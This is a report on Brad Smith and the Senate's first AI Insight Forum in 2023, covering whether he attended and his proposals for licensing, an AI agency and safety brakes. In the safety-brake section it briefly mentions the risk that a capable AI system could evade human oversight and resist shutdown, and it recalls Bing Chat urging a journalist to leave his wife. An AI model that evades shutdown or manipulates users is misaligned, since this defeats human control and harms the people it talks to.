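# Brad Smith and the Senate's First AI Insight Forum, September 2023

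## The forum, its guest list and the evidence on Smith's attendance

On 13 September 2023 Chuck Schumer, a New York Democrat and then the US Senate majority leader, held a closed meeting on Capitol Hill about how Congress should regulate artificial intelligence (AI). It was the first of nine AI Insight Forum sessions that he and three other senators ran that autumn. Senators listened to technology executives, union leaders, researchers and civil rights advocates.

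The day before Schumer's forum, Brad Smith, the vice chair and president of Microsoft, testified at an open Senate hearing in favour of licences for advanced AI models and an independent agency to oversee them. Two news outlets reported that he would also attend the forum. He was not on the list of 22 participants that circulated beforehand, but he is on the list that the host senators published in May 2024.

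Satya Nadella heads Microsoft as chairman and chief executive, while Smith is responsible for law and public policy. According to The Conference Board's short profile *Brad Smith*, Smith leads roughly 2,000 business, legal and corporate affairs staff in 54 countries and represents Microsoft in public on AI, cybersecurity, privacy, human rights and several other matters. He still held the post in July 2026, when *Microsoft’s Brad Smith on Washington’s AI policy* (Nolan, 2026) reported his views on the federal government's approach to AI.

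### Why Schumer held forums

Schumer began his effort in June 2023 with three other senators, Democrat Martin Heinrich of New Mexico and Republicans Mike Rounds of South Dakota and Todd Young of Indiana. On 6 June the four wrote to their colleagues to announce three senators-only briefings on AI, the last of them classified, according to Nextgov's *Schumer says 'don't count Congress out' when it comes to regulating AI* (2023). On 21 June Schumer gave a speech calling AI a "moment of revolution" and promising "exceedingly ambitious" bipartisan legislation. *Top Democrat Chuck Schumer calls A.I. a ‘moment of revolution’* (Jalonick, 2023) reported that he also admitted Congress was in many ways starting from scratch.

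The SAFE Innovation Framework, a set of policy objectives rather than a bill, accompanied the speech. Schumer explained its main idea again when he opened the first forum, in remarks published by Senate Democrats as *Majority Leader Schumer Opening Remarks For The Senate’s Inaugural AI Insight Forum*. He used "innovation" in two senses. Transformative innovation meant new cures, better education, a more secure food supply and stronger national security. Sustainable innovation meant the tools and legislation that would make AI systems accountable, transparent and secure. Schumer argued that without safeguards the systems could undermine innovation altogether, and that government would have to require safeguards because some companies and foreign adversaries would never adopt them voluntarily. In those remarks he did not propose a particular regulator or a licensing regime (a rule that certain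 AI models or uses may operate only with a government licence), both of which Smith was asking for.

In an ordinary committee hearing, senators question a few witnesses. Schumer thought this format would not work for a subject as complex as AI. At an IBM event in July, he said he wanted "the best of the best sitting at the table, talking to one another" while senators and their staff "just listen", VentureBeat reported. The hosts gave another reason in *Driving U.S. Innovation in Artificial Intelligence* (2024), the policy roadmap they published as the Senate AI Working Group after the forums. No single committee could have held the whole discussion, because AI does not fall neatly within any one committee's jurisdiction.

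The hosts always described the forums as an addition to hearings, and events support that description, although VentureBeat described them as a replacement. Young said the committees would stay "in the driver's seat" on legislation. Any bill would still have to come from them. In a floor speech the week before the first forum, reproduced in Senate Democrats' *Majority Leader Schumer Floor Remarks On The Senate’s First AI Insight Forum*, Schumer noted that committees had already held at least eight hearings on AI. Two Senate subcommittees held more on 12 September, and Smith testified at one of them.

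Schumer's original list had ten topics, from "asking the right questions" to "guarding against doomsday scenarios", which the hosts fitted into nine sessions. The opening session was general. The others covered innovation (24 October), the workforce and high-impact uses of AI (both 1 November), elections and privacy (both 8 November), transparency and copyright (29 November), and long-term risks and national security (both 6 December). More than 150 experts took part. Smith is listed only for the opening session, and Microsoft sent other staff to the sessions on the workforce, elections and national security.

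### The 22 announced participants

The guest list came out in stages, with Nadella on it from the start. Axios (2023) reported the first guests on 28 August, citing unnamed sources: Elon Musk, Mark Zuckerberg, Sundar Pichai, Sam Altman, Jensen Huang, Bill Gates, Eric Schmidt and, for Microsoft, Nadella. Two days later, Schumer's press office released more names, including the heads of IBM, Hugging Face and Palantir (Edgerton, 2023, *Bill Gates, CEOs of IBM and Palantir to Join Schumer’s AI Forum*). VentureBeat then published the full list of 22.

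Twelve of the 22 led, had co-founded or had once led a technology company. Ten were still in post:

- Sam Altman of OpenAI
- Jack Clark of Anthropic
- Clément Delangue of Hugging Face, which hosts openly shared AI models
- Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia
- Alex Karp of Palantir, a data analysis company
- Arvind Krishna of IBM
- Elon Musk of X and Tesla
- Satya Nadella of Microsoft
- Sundar Pichai of Google
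- Mark Zuckerberg of Meta

The other two were Gates, formerly chief executive of Microsoft, and Schmidt, formerly chief executive of Google.

Two more participants, Eric Fanning of the Aerospace Industries Association and Charles Rivkin of the Motion Picture Association, led industry associations. Three were union presidents: Elizabeth Shuler of the AFL-CIO (the main American union federation), Randi Weingarten of the American Federation of Teachers and Meredith Stiehm of the Writers Guild.

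The remaining five came from research and civil society. Deborah Raji studied AI at the University of California, Berkeley, and Rumman Chowdhury had co-founded the nonprofit Humane Intelligence. Tristan Harris had co-founded the Center for Humane Technology, which criticised the large platforms. Janet Murguía led UnidosUS, a Latino civil rights organisation, and Maya Wiley led the Leadership Conference on Civil and Human Rights.

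Twelve of the 22 participants, or 55%, came from technology companies. Miller (2023), in *US Senate AI 'Insight Forum' Tracker*, a running record for the news site Tech Policy Press, put the share from high-profile technology companies at "around sixty percent". Miller did not give a breakdown, but one more person would bring the share to 59%. Including the two industry associations raises it to 64%, and leaving out Gates and Schmidt, who no longer ran their companies, lowers it to 45%. On any of these counts, technology companies had more seats than the unions, researchers and civil society groups, who had eight.

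Schumer told the participants that they were "a very balanced group". He seems to have meant their range of views, because he went on to mention skeptics from labour and civil rights groups and from inside the industry. Julia Stoyanovich, who directs the Center for Responsible AI at New York University and took part in the fourth forum, was thinking of numbers when she told Miller she was unhappy that the first forum, "perhaps the most visible", had not been balanced. She thought the later ones had more diverse voices. After the second forum, the writer and director Justine Bateman complained that only one of the 43 witnesses so far, Stiehm, was an artist.

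### Whether Smith was in the room

The claim that Smith attended started with two reports that he planned to, neither of which is evidence that he did. The producers of POLITICO Tech described him as "among the tech leaders joining the Senate's big AI forum today" in the notes to *What Microsoft’s Brad Smith wants from Schumer on AI*, a podcast episode released on the day of the forum. The episode was an interview with Smith, so they had good reason to know his plans. In *Transcript*, an introduction to the text of the 12 September hearing, Miller (2023) wrote that Smith "will also be in attendance" on the Wednesday and that Huang would join him.

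News coverage of the meeting identifies Nadella as Microsoft's representative. Cecilia Kang, reporting for The New York Times, wrote that Schumer had invited 22 guests, who sat at a crescent-shaped table in the Kennedy Caucus Room, with Huang next to Nadella. Kang mentioned Smith once, as a witness at the hearing the day before. An Associated Press report in Fortune (2023) likewise put the number of participants at "almost two dozen". Schumer's remarks outside the room, recorded in Senate Democrats' *TRANSCRIPT*, mention Gates but no other current or former Microsoft figure.

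This omission is only weak evidence that Smith was absent, since Kang named just ten of the 22 announced guests and left out all three union leaders on the list. The count of 22 is slightly stronger evidence, because Tech Policy Press kept to it. In late November Miller gave a total of 127 attendees for the first seven forums, which adds up only if the first forum is counted as 22. So the outlet that had said Smith was coming did not later count him as a participant. But Miller may have still been using the announced list, and a count of invited speakers would leave out anyone who came with them.

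Official evidence that Smith attended came eight months later. In an appendix to their May 2024 roadmap, the four host senators, who called themselves the Senate AI Working Group, listed 31 participants in the inaugural forum and described the appendix as a "comprehensive list of attendees". The list is alphabetical by first name, with "Brad Smith – President, Microsoft" fifth and Nadella twenty-seventh. It deserves more weight than the advance reports because the people who ran the meeting published it after the event. Rounds and Schumer each host a copy with the same 31 names, but these are copies of one document and count as one piece of evidence.

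All 22 announced participants are among the 31. The nine others have something in common:

| Added name | Position in the appendix | Announced participant from the same organisation |
|---|---|---|
| Ylli Bajraktari | Chief executive, Special Competitive Studies Project | Eric Schmidt, its chair |
| Nick Clegg | Vice president of global affairs, Meta | Mark Zuckerberg |
| Patrik Gayer | Global AI policy adviser, Tesla | Elon Musk |
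| Laura MacCleery | Senior director of public policy, UnidosUS | Janet Murguía |
| Aza Raskin | Co-founder, Center for Humane Technology | Tristan Harris |
| Shyam Sankar | Chief technology officer, Palantir | Alex Karp |
| Brad Smith | President, Microsoft | Satya Nadella |
| Karyn Temple | Senior executive vice president, Motion Picture Association | Charles Rivkin |
| Kent Walker | President of global affairs, Google | Sundar Pichai |

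Each of the nine was a second person from an organisation that already had a seat. Several did policy work, and Clegg and Walker had jobs at Meta and Google much like Smith's at Microsoft. Some of the 22 probably brought a senior colleague, and Senate staff recorded everyone who came. If so, the press count and the official list are both correct, and Smith accompanied Nadella. This is an inference, because the senators did not explain why their list is longer than the announced one.

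We also can't assume that companions stayed silent. Raskin is one of the nine, but *Inside the First AI Insight Forum in Washington* (2023), the notes to the Center for Humane Technology's podcast, lists both Harris and Raskin as "invited speakers" and introduces an account of what they communicated in their statements. At least one person missing from the announced list therefore seems to have spoken. By contrast, no known account by a participant quotes Smith, and no known photo caption or Microsoft statement places him at the table. The lack of a written statement from him means little, because the Senate AI Working Group linked to statements from the later forums but to none from the first.

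For Smith to have been absent, the hosts' official list would have to be wrong about him, and he would have to have dropped a plan that two outlets reported. Senate staff might have compiled the list from the names of people they expected, but there is a small sign that they updated it. For the fourth forum, Miller listed Janelle Jones as the representative of the Service Employees International Union, while the Senate AI Working Group listed Alvin Velazquez. That looks like a late substitution that the staff recorded, although Miller may simply have had the wrong name.

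He was therefore very probably in the room, and most likely there with Nadella. Whether he said anything is unknown.

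## What Smith asked Congress for: licences, an agency and safety brakes

At the open hearing on 12 September, Senator Richard Blumenthal of Connecticut thanked Smith, who he said "has to be here tomorrow to talk to my colleagues privately". The remark, recorded in the Senate Judiciary Committee's official transcript, *Oversight of A.I* (2025), supports two press reports that expected Smith at the forum. The transcript is also the best guide to what he wanted from Congress that week. He had been asking for much the same since May: licences for the most powerful AI models, a new agency to issue them, and a way to switch off AI systems that run critical infrastructure.

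### From the May blueprint to the hearing

Smith set out his case on 25 May 2023 in a Washington speech, which he released as a podcast episode, *Governing AI*. Microsoft published a longer version the same day as a white paper, *Governing AI* (2023). A week earlier, Sam Altman of OpenAI had asked Blumenthal's subcommittee for a licensing regime. Microsoft endorsed the idea and backed a new regulator to run it. Its endorsement was hardly independent, since Microsoft was OpenAI's close partner and had built the supercomputer in Iowa on which OpenAI developed GPT-4. Kahn (2023), in *Microsoft*, reported that Google had not asked for a new agency that week and wanted existing regulators to update their rules instead.

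In June, Smith told a TechUK conference that a powerful model should probably have to pass a safety review and get a licence before deployment, like an aeroplane, a bus or a car. City AM's *Microsoft rallies behind licensing regime for AI firms to ensure safety* reported the speech.

By September, Congress had a proposal that Smith could support. On 8 September, Blumenthal, who chaired the subcommittee, and its senior Republican, Josh Hawley of Missouri, announced the Blumenthal-Hawley framework, an outline for an AI law. Blumenthal hoped to have a detailed proposal ready by the end of the year, according to Inside Privacy's *Senators Release Bipartisan Framework for AI Legislation* (2023).

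AGORA's *Bipartisan Framework for U.S. AI Act* (2023) reproduces the text, which is only five paragraphs long. The senators wanted an independent oversight body to register and license companies that develop sophisticated general-purpose models, such as GPT-4, or models for high-risk situations, such as facial recognition. Licence holders would have to manage risks, test models before deployment, govern their data and report harmful incidents. The body could audit applicants and would run a public database of AI models and their failures. Its staff would work under strict conflict-of-interest rules because the senators worried about regulatory capture, in which regulated companies shape the rules to their own advantage.

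Smith endorsed nearly all of this in his written testimony, *Developing and deploying AI responsibly* (2023). He mainly wanted to add encouragement for government to use AI in its own services.

### Who would need a licence

Smith divided AI into three layers and wanted different rules for each.

| Layer | Example | What Smith proposed |
|---|---|---|
| Applications | ChatGPT, Bing Chat | Mostly existing law, with extra rules for high-risk uses |
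| Models | GPT-4 | Licences for the most capable models only |
| Cloud infrastructure | Data centres that train or run those models | Licences for the operators |

Smith saw no need for a new law to stop banks from discriminating by race when they use AI to assess mortgage applications, because existing law already prohibits it. He also thought most AI models needed no new rules, with the exception of frontier models, those at or beyond the most advanced capabilities available at the time. He argued that their abilities were hard to predict and that developers sometimes found the limits only by releasing a model to a controlled group of users.

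The developer of a frontier model might have to notify the regulator before a large training run, look for dangerous capabilities, and have both its own staff and outside experts test the model before release. Monitoring would continue after release. The data centre operator would need a separate licence, which would depend on its cybersecurity, physical security and safety systems.

Smith never gave a numerical threshold for frontier models. In the white paper, Microsoft suggested starting with the amount of computing power used to train a model, because regulators could measure it. The company admitted that this was an imperfect guide, since better algorithms would produce equally capable models with less computing power. It wanted regulators to move soon to a test of what a model could do, but nobody had such a test ready. When Senator Jon Ossoff, a Georgia Democrat, asked at the hearing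 how a law should define the threshold, Smith called it one of the critical questions that people were still working to answer.

Ossoff then asked whether the licence would be for training a model, selling it or using it. Smith said it should "mostly" be a licence to deploy, and that a company might only have to tell the authorities when a training run began and ended. This was narrower than his written proposals. In May Microsoft had proposed a licence "to develop or deploy" a highly capable model, and Smith's written testimony in September also covered both stages.

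If a company needed a licence only to deploy a model, it could finish training a dangerous one before the government had a chance to refuse. Microsoft had pointed out in May that moving a trained model from one country to another was trivial.

Ossoff also asked whether Microsoft would need permission to use a GPT model in Office, or whether the model would need a licence before anyone offered it to Microsoft. Smith said it was more the latter. He compared the model to a new Boeing aircraft, which the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) certifies before United Airlines can fly it. This puts most of the burden on the developer, which builds the model or system, and less on the deployer, which puts it to use.

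It leaves unclear, though, how licensing would apply to high-risk uses. Smith had opened his testimony by asking for licences for those uses too, and he told Ossoff that they included decisions affecting people's privacy, civil liberties or children. He did not explain whether a hospital or an employer making such decisions with an already licensed model would need its own licence.

### What the agency would do, and what it would leave to others

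Blumenthal asked whether licensing and an oversight body would be enough to guard against harms such as discrimination and surveillance. Smith replied that licensing was "indispensable in certain high-risk scenarios" but could not deal with everything. He did not want to move the approval of every new drug from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to an AI agency, for example. He said the FDA and every other agency that enforces the law would have to learn to assess AI themselves.

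Under this plan, the new agency would have expertise in frontier models, while the FDA would remain the expert on drugs. A drug company that used a licensed model to run a clinical trial would presumably still have to satisfy the FDA that the trial was sound. Blumenthal agreed that AI would be used in cars, aircraft and toys, which already had regulators, but he wanted the central body to have a larger role than Smith did, adapting existing rules and writing new ones where they fell short.

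The agency Smith proposed would also work with foreign regulators. In his written testimony, he said he hoped a system judged safe in one country could qualify as safe in another, much as common aviation standards let an aircraft fly from Brussels to New York without a refit.

Smith also asked Congress to require federal contractors to declare that they followed standards based on the AI Risk Management Framework, a guide from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). The rule would not need a new agency, and it would start with AI systems that affect people's rights or their access to important services. Microsoft had already promised to follow the NIST guide, so the rule would have been less of a burden for it than for competitors that had not.

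### Safety brakes and the power grid

Smith used "safety brake" to mean a built-in way to detect unintended behaviour in an AI system and switch the system off. He took the idea from Elisha Otis, who won public trust in lifts at the New York World's Fair in 1854 by standing on a raised platform, cutting its cable and letting the brake catch it.

The proposal had four parts. First, regulators would decide which systems needed a brake. Smith suggested starting with highly capable systems that met four criteria:

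- The system takes decisions or actions that affect a large network.
- It processes or directs physical inputs and outputs.
- It works at least partly on its own.
- Its failure could cause harm on a large scale.

Suppose a power company uses an AI system to decide how much electricity each station generates and to open and close switches on the grid. The system meets all four criteria because it acts on a large network, controls physical equipment, works without an operator approving each step, and could cause a regional blackout. The same company's customer service chatbot would not need a brake, and Microsoft gave customer service agents as an example of low-risk AI within critical industries.

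Second, the developer would have to build the grid system so that it could detect unintended consequences and disengage. Third, the power company, as deployer, would have to test the system regularly and prove that its staff could work the brake. Fourth, the system could run only in a licensed data centre, whose operator would have a separate means of stopping it if the first brake failed. Smith himself had used a power company as an example in May, saying it should be able to slow the model down or turn it off.

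The second brake, the more original part of the plan, has a weakness. Microsoft stressed that the data centre need not belong to a large cloud provider, because an infrastructure operator could build its own and qualify for a licence. But a power company that did so would control both brakes, and a management or security failure there could disable them together.

The comparison with lifts is also limited, because a stopped lift is usually safe, while a grid has to keep running. People or simpler software must therefore be ready to take over the moment the AI system shuts down. Smith wanted proof that the system would remain under human control "at all times", but left the details of any handover to later rules.

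Microsoft itself raised the most obvious objection to safety brakes, that a system more capable than people might work around them. The company replied that the Alignment Research Center, an independent group, had tested GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude and found neither capable enough to evade human oversight and become hard to shut down. That finding, from early 2023, covered only those two models and could not show that a brake would work on a stronger one. Microsoft said this was why frontier models needed their own regulation. The safety brake therefore depended on the licensing regime to keep out models that could defeat it.

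Smith wrote that the Blumenthal-Hawley framework recognised the role of safety brakes. The senators used the phrase more broadly, to include telling people when AI was making decisions about them and giving them a right to human review. Those measures would help someone whom an algorithm had turned down for a loan, but they have little to do with shutting down a system that is mismanaging a power grid.

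### Know your customer, cloud and content

Banks must check who their customers are and watch for suspicious transactions, to avoid helping criminals launder money. Smith wanted similar duties for AI and called them "KY3C", for customer, cloud and content.

The customer duty would apply mainly to cloud operators, who would have to know who was using highly capable models in their data centres, at least for sensitive purposes. In some cases the developer or the company offering the application would also have to know. The cloud duty would require developers to run their most capable models only in licensed data centres.

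These two duties were also a way to enforce the model licences. In the white paper Microsoft suggested that data centre operators could report any use of computing power that looked like a large training run, which would help a regulator find developers who had not applied for a licence. At the hearing Smith said the duties could also serve foreign policy. The government might let Nvidia export chips to a country it had some qualms about, on condition that they went to a licensed data centre run by a trusted company, which would check its customers and block certain uses.

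The content duty would require deployers to label images, audio and video that AI had produced or altered, at least where there was a significant risk of harm. Senator John Kennedy, a Louisiana Republican, asked whether people had a right to know that a "robot" had made what they were seeing. Smith said they generally did, but made an exception for writing. He pointed out that senators do not announce which paragraphs of a speech their staff drafted, and he thought a draft written with AI help might deserve the same treatment.

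Smith acknowledged that all this checking could conflict with privacy and free expression, and he left the balance for further discussion.

### The objections

The companies asking for licensing could afford to pay for it. After the hearing, GeekWire raised the concern with Smith that only some companies would have the lawyers and funds to get through the process. He agreed that this was a danger. He said a regime open only to a few companies would be "a huge step backwards", and that a lot of thought had to go into who needed a licence and how onerous licensing should be. He had told Ossoff much the same.

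In this reply Smith accepted the objection but did not resolve it. He offered no reduced fees, exemptions for small firms or deadlines for the regulator's decisions. He did offer a narrow scope. If only a handful of frontier models need licences, most small developers are protected because they never have to apply. But this does not help a small company that tries to compete at the frontier, where Microsoft and OpenAI had most to gain from keeping others out. In May Smith had said openly that Microsoft fitted in "at every layer" of the system he wanted to regulate. Microsoft, a likely applicant for a licence, had also offered to help governments define the threshold and the licence requirements.

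Kahn pointed out that the developer of an openly released model could hardly meet a duty to know the customer, because anyone can download the model and use it for almost anything. Kahn also mentioned a startup, Together, that proposed to train large models on spare computing capacity, including people's laptops, which would bypass licensed data centres.

Smith asked Ossoff to imagine an academic who releases an open model that does only four things well, including helping to create a dangerous virus. The model would be cheap and far from the frontier in general ability, but it would still need controls. Smith called this a conundrum. Microsoft's answer so far was to build safety systems into its data centres so that people could run open models there without causing such harm, but that works only for people who choose to use those data centres.

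William Dally, Nvidia's chief scientist, testified beside Smith and raised the same weakness. He said most models would fit on a large USB drive and developers could train them anywhere in the world. He concluded that government could effectively regulate how models are used but would struggle to regulate their creation. Smith's preference for a licence to deploy is close to this view, though his reasons were different.

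Smith and Dally disagreed more clearly about the danger. Dally called uncontrollable artificial general intelligence "science fiction, not reality", because people would always decide how much power to give a model. Smith, who spoke next, said safety brakes were needed to keep such threats in science fiction. Their practical positions were closer than these remarks suggest. For critical uses, Dally wanted a person between the model's output and any serious harm, which would partly serve as a safety brake, and he accepted stricter licensing in high-risk sectors where necessary.

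Their disagreement matters most for general-purpose models. If Dally was right, one reason to license them before release disappears. Smith still had two others: people might misuse the models, as in his virus example, and developers could not fully predict what the models would do.

Woodrow Hartzog, a law professor at Boston University, told the senators that transparency, efforts to reduce bias and ethical principles were only "half measures", and that companies turned audits, assessments and certifications into box-checking. Smith had already read the argument and said Hartzog was right, but he adopted Hartzog's slogan without his proposals. Hartzog wanted broad legal duties of loyalty and care, and outright bans on emotion recognition, predictive policing, social scoring and biometric surveillance in public places. He also wanted lawmakers to ask whether some systems should exist at all.

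When Senator Mazie Hirono, a Hawaii Democrat, asked what a half measure was, Smith said only that the term needed defining. Hartzog later defined it as something necessary but not sufficient, which gives the illusion of having done enough and leaves the business model alone. Smith had already described licensing as necessary but not sufficient. Licensing does have an advantage over a company's own ethical principles, because a regulator can refuse a licence. Smith also wanted Congress to replace Section 230, the law that protects online platforms from liability for what their users post, with something better suited to AI.

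Hawley challenged Smith over Bing Chat, a chatbot Microsoft had already released and let children use from the age of 13. He asked Smith to raise the age limit and verify ages properly, and brought up a New York Times journalist whom the chatbot had urged to leave his wife. Smith replied that the journalist had spent two hours trying to break the system, that Microsoft had fixed the problem by the next day, and that an eighth grader could use such a tool to learn algebra. Hawley said this amounted to asking parents to trust Microsoft. Smith answered, "I'm not asking for trust," and said this was why there should be a licensing obligation, but Hawley pointed out that none existed.

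Hawley made the stronger argument in this exchange. Microsoft could have raised Bing Chat's age limit without waiting for Congress, while a future licence could not protect a child using it that week. A licence may not have helped much anyway. Under Smith's scheme, it would mostly have covered the model underneath the chatbot, and the framework dealt with children separately, by calling for strict limits on generative AI that involves them.

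Smith promised Hawley further details. His written answers (Smith, 2023) cover seven questions from the senator, none about AI licensing. He defended the age limit of 13 and did not offer to raise it. He described a small trial on Microsoft's Xbox service that matched adults' selfies to their identity documents, but he thought such methods needed more research before companies used them widely.

At the hearing, Smith said he did not believe that an engineer in China could see what an American child typed into Bing Chat. He qualified this in a later written answer, explaining that engineers outside the United States had no standing access to chats linked to people's names, but could obtain chats without account details when their work required it.

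### Industry standards and government rules

Smith expected government to build on rules that industry had already started. When Ossoff asked about licensing, he listed industry standards first, national regulation second and international coordination third, and he said civil aviation had worked this way since the 1940s. Companies had already begun with the voluntary, non-binding safety commitments they made to the White House from July 2023. Signatories promised to test their models for dangers before release, invest in security and help people identify AI-generated content. Microsoft was among the first to sign, and eight more companies, including Nvidia, joined on the day of the hearing.

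Smith called the pledges a strong foundation and wanted Congress to go further with binding law, because he thought the risks were too important to leave to self-regulation alone. Binding law would answer part of Hartzog's complaint about industry-led policy, since a company that broke the rules could lose its licence. The worry about regulatory capture would remain, because the companies would still have written the first draft of the rules.

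Other technology companies were less keen on regulation. In the POLITICO Tech interview released on the day of the forum, Smith told the host, Steven Overly, why he thought they should also support new rules.

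## What was said on 13 September and the dispute over closed doors

Anyone could listen to that interview, but the forum, held the same day, was closed to the press and public, and no full transcript of it has appeared. Miller wrote that little was known about it beyond official statements, quick remarks to reporters and leaks. A few participants gave longer accounts, including Maya Wiley on CNN and Tristan Harris and Aza Raskin on podcasts.

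### How the meeting ran

The hosts spoke first. Schumer's office released his opening remarks, and Fox News obtained the text prepared for Rounds, who told the room that it would be hard to tell whether AI had written his speech, though it had not. Each participant then had three minutes on a topic of their choice before Schumer and Rounds led a group discussion, according to Jalonick and O'Brien's evening story for the Associated Press, *Chuck Schumer says he asked Musk, Gates and others* (2023). Opening statements from 22 people would have taken just over an hour.

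Reports differ on how long the meeting lasted. Confino (2023), in *As Musk and Zuckerberg visit the Senate to advise on AI policy*, described a three-hour meeting, as did Kang. Jalonick and O'Brien called it "daylong", and Miller noted that the second forum's three hours were half the time allotted to the first. Confino and Kang were probably describing only the morning session. The Associated Press published an earlier story by Jalonick and O'Brien, *Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk and Bill Gates huddle for hours* (2023), at 1:06 p.m. It already mentioned the disagreement over licences, so the subject had come up by early afternoon.

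All 100 senators were invited. Schumer told reporters that day that over 60 came, and the next day he said about 70. Miller said more than 65. Apart from the hosts, the senators could only listen. Elizabeth Warren, a Massachusetts Democrat who attended, described the guests at a big round table while the senators "ask no questions", according to Axios' *Musk, other tech giants agree legislation needed to regulate AI*.

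### What the participants said

Some remarks are better documented than others. Meta published Zuckerberg's opening speech as *Mark Zuckerberg’s Remarks at AI Forum* (2023), for example, while the report that Krishna opposed licences originally came from one anonymous source.

| Speaker | Reported remarks | Where the report comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Mark Zuckerberg | Congress should support both innovation and safeguards | His prepared text, published by Meta |
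| Sam Altman | Government should lead, with OpenAI as a partner | His prepared text, quoted by Axios |
| Bill Gates | AI could help feed the hungry | Schumer, speaking on the record |
| Elon Musk and Eric Schmidt | AI poses existential risks | Unnamed attendee, in Jalonick and O'Brien |
| Arvind Krishna | Companies should not need licences | Unnamed attendee, in Jalonick and O'Brien |
| Sundar Pichai | AI could help solve health and energy problems | News report by Kang |
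| Deborah Raji | AI is already doing harm | Raji herself, in Jalonick and O'Brien |
| Tristan Harris and Aza Raskin | Criticism of Meta's language model, with Zuckerberg present | Their own podcast, from the Center for Humane Technology |
| Satya Nadella | AI should be a copilot, not an autopilot | Paraphrase by Senator Maria Cantwell |

A prepared text is good evidence of what a speaker planned to say, but he may have cut or changed it on the day.

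Very little is known about what Nadella said. Cantwell, a Democrat from Microsoft's home state of Washington, told reporters about his copilot remark, but her paraphrase does not establish his exact words or whether he mentioned licences. "Copilot" was also Microsoft's brand name for its AI assistants. The remark is consistent with Smith's view that people should stay in control of AI, but this shows little because executives would rarely say otherwise.

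Schumer gave the fullest on-the-record summary in his remarks outside the room, which Senate Democrats published. He said the participants had discussed bias, job losses and "doomsday scenarios", as well as curing cancer and strengthening national defence. One person, whom he did not name, had asked for $32 billion for what he called transformational innovation. Miller's list of topics also includes election deepfakes and privacy, including facial recognition and location tracking. Nobody proposed new voluntary commitments.

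### The split over licences and an agency

Krishna's opposition to licensing is the best-known disagreement from the meeting. The midday story relied on one attendee, who asked for anonymity because of the forum's rules. The evening story attributed the same points to "attendees", so someone else may have confirmed them.

IBM's public statements make the leak credible. "Regulate AI risk, not AI algorithms," Krishna urged in a statement quoted in techitcom's *AI and You*, adding that government should regulate how people use AI products. IBM also argued against licensing in a policy statement carried by IT-Online, warning that licences would raise costs, put small companies and open-source developers at a disadvantage and protect the market power of a few firms. It called this a form of regulatory capture. Krishna may have used the same arguments at the forum, but the leak gave only his position.

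IBM and Microsoft both wanted rules for high-risk uses of AI, but they differed over the underlying models. Smith wanted frontier models licensed before release, regardless of how customers later used them. IBM preferred to regulate specific risky uses rather than the technology itself. Under IBM's approach, a hospital using a model to choose treatments might face strict rules, while the company that built the model could release it without seeking approval.

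It is unclear who defended licensing against Krishna. Microsoft and OpenAI had both endorsed it before September, but no known account quotes Nadella, Altman or Smith arguing for it at the forum. The attendee said only that other companies favoured it, which was already public.

Participants also disagreed about who should regulate AI. Miller reported that some wanted a new AI agency, while others preferred to use existing authorities such as NIST. NIST writes standards and guidance but has no power to license or punish companies, so relying on it would mean either a much weaker system than Smith's or a new law to change NIST's role.

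Musk supported creating a new body. During a break he told reporters that it was important to have a "referee", and after the meeting he called for a federal department of AI. He made both remarks to the press, so they are poor evidence of what he told the senators. He also may not have wanted the licensing that Smith wanted, since a department could exist without issuing licences.

Senators also left with different ideas. Michael Bennet, a Colorado Democrat, said the forum had "reinforced" the need for an independent agency to regulate AI and social media. At a news conference the next day, Rounds described a more modest suggestion from the meeting (News From The States, *U.S. Senate to examine AI’s wide-ranging impact, Schumer and Rounds say*). A single body could gather experts from universities and the national laboratories to advise existing agencies and Senate committees. Schumer called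 whether to create a new agency one of the biggest questions Congress had to answer. He also thought a universal AI policy was probably impractical and that Congress might have to legislate on some issues first, starting with elections.

The unnamed attendee noticed broad support for some kind of independent assessment of AI systems. This could have been a small first step towards Smith's scheme, because an assessor can report that a model is dangerous but can't keep it off the market, as a licensing body can.

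### What the show of hands settled

Schumer said he asked everyone in the room whether government needed to play a role in regulating AI, and that "every single person raised their hands". No participant is known to have disputed his account. He did not say whether "everyone" included the senators.

He told the story again when he opened the second forum in October. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University and former White House adviser who was there, told Miller that it had established a baseline. He thought the question from then on was what regulation should look like and how it should work, and that the rest was "a question of degree".

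That is fair up to a point, but the question was very easy to say yes to. Krishna could raise his hand for rules on risky uses, Altman for licences and Musk for a new department. Someone who thought existing law was enough could also have raised a hand, since enforcing it is a role for government too. Raising a hand did not commit anyone to a particular rule or to paying for it. Refusing would also have been awkward, with the Senate majority leader asking and dozens of senators watching.

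The second forum showed how much disagreement could exist within this kind of consensus. The guests included the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen, who a week earlier had published a manifesto that, in Miller's words, "appeared to equate AI regulation with murder". The day after the forum, Schumer still told the Senate that everybody had agreed government had to be involved (*Majority Leader Schumer Floor Remarks On The Success Of The Second Bipartisan*).

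Schumer used the show of hands mainly to argue for trying to pass legislation. This helped because executives who had accepted regulation in principle would find it harder to argue later that AI needed none. It did not help him choose between Smith's licences and Krishna's rules for risky uses.

### For and against closing the doors

In June, three months before the forum, the Center for AI and Digital Policy, which assesses countries' AI policies, wrote to Schumer to object to the closed briefings he was holding for senators. It argued that Congress should work in the open and that the public should hear about any risks senators had found in AI. VentureBeat reported the letter when it revealed that the forum would also be closed.

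Warren thought closed sessions for technology companies set a "terrible precedent" for making law and said she did not understand why the press could not come in. Hawley refused to attend what he called a "giant cocktail party for big tech". He told Fox Business (*Josh Hawley says tech CEOs will 'absolutely' use AI to censor conservatives*) that the meeting should have been public. He also thought it was wrong to treat advice from "the biggest monopolists in the world" as a breakthrough.

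Sarah Myers West of the AI Now Institute, a nonprofit that studies the social effects of AI, made a similar point about the guests. She estimated their combined wealth at $550 billion and found it hard to see how such a group could represent the public. Raji, a participant, was milder. She said the organisers had taken a lot of care to make the conversation "as balanced as it could be", but it remained to be seen whose advice the senators would follow.

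Schumer mainly argued that senators needed to learn about a highly technical subject from people who understood it. He compared the forums to the work that led to the CHIPS and Science Act of 2022, which funded American semiconductor manufacturing and authorised spending on scientific research. He also praised the participants for speaking to each other "unvarnished". Young had already said that committees would keep control of legislation, and Schumer promised the same in his opening remarks.

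The point about committees answers the fear that senators would write a law in secret well, since any bill would still have to pass through Congress, where the public could read it. It answers Warren and Hawley less well, because by then an executive might already have persuaded senators with a claim that nobody outside the room had a chance to challenge.

Venkatasubramanian called the closed format a trade-off. He told VentureBeat that people can be more direct when they do not have to stick to public talking points, but that "there's no accountability for what's said".

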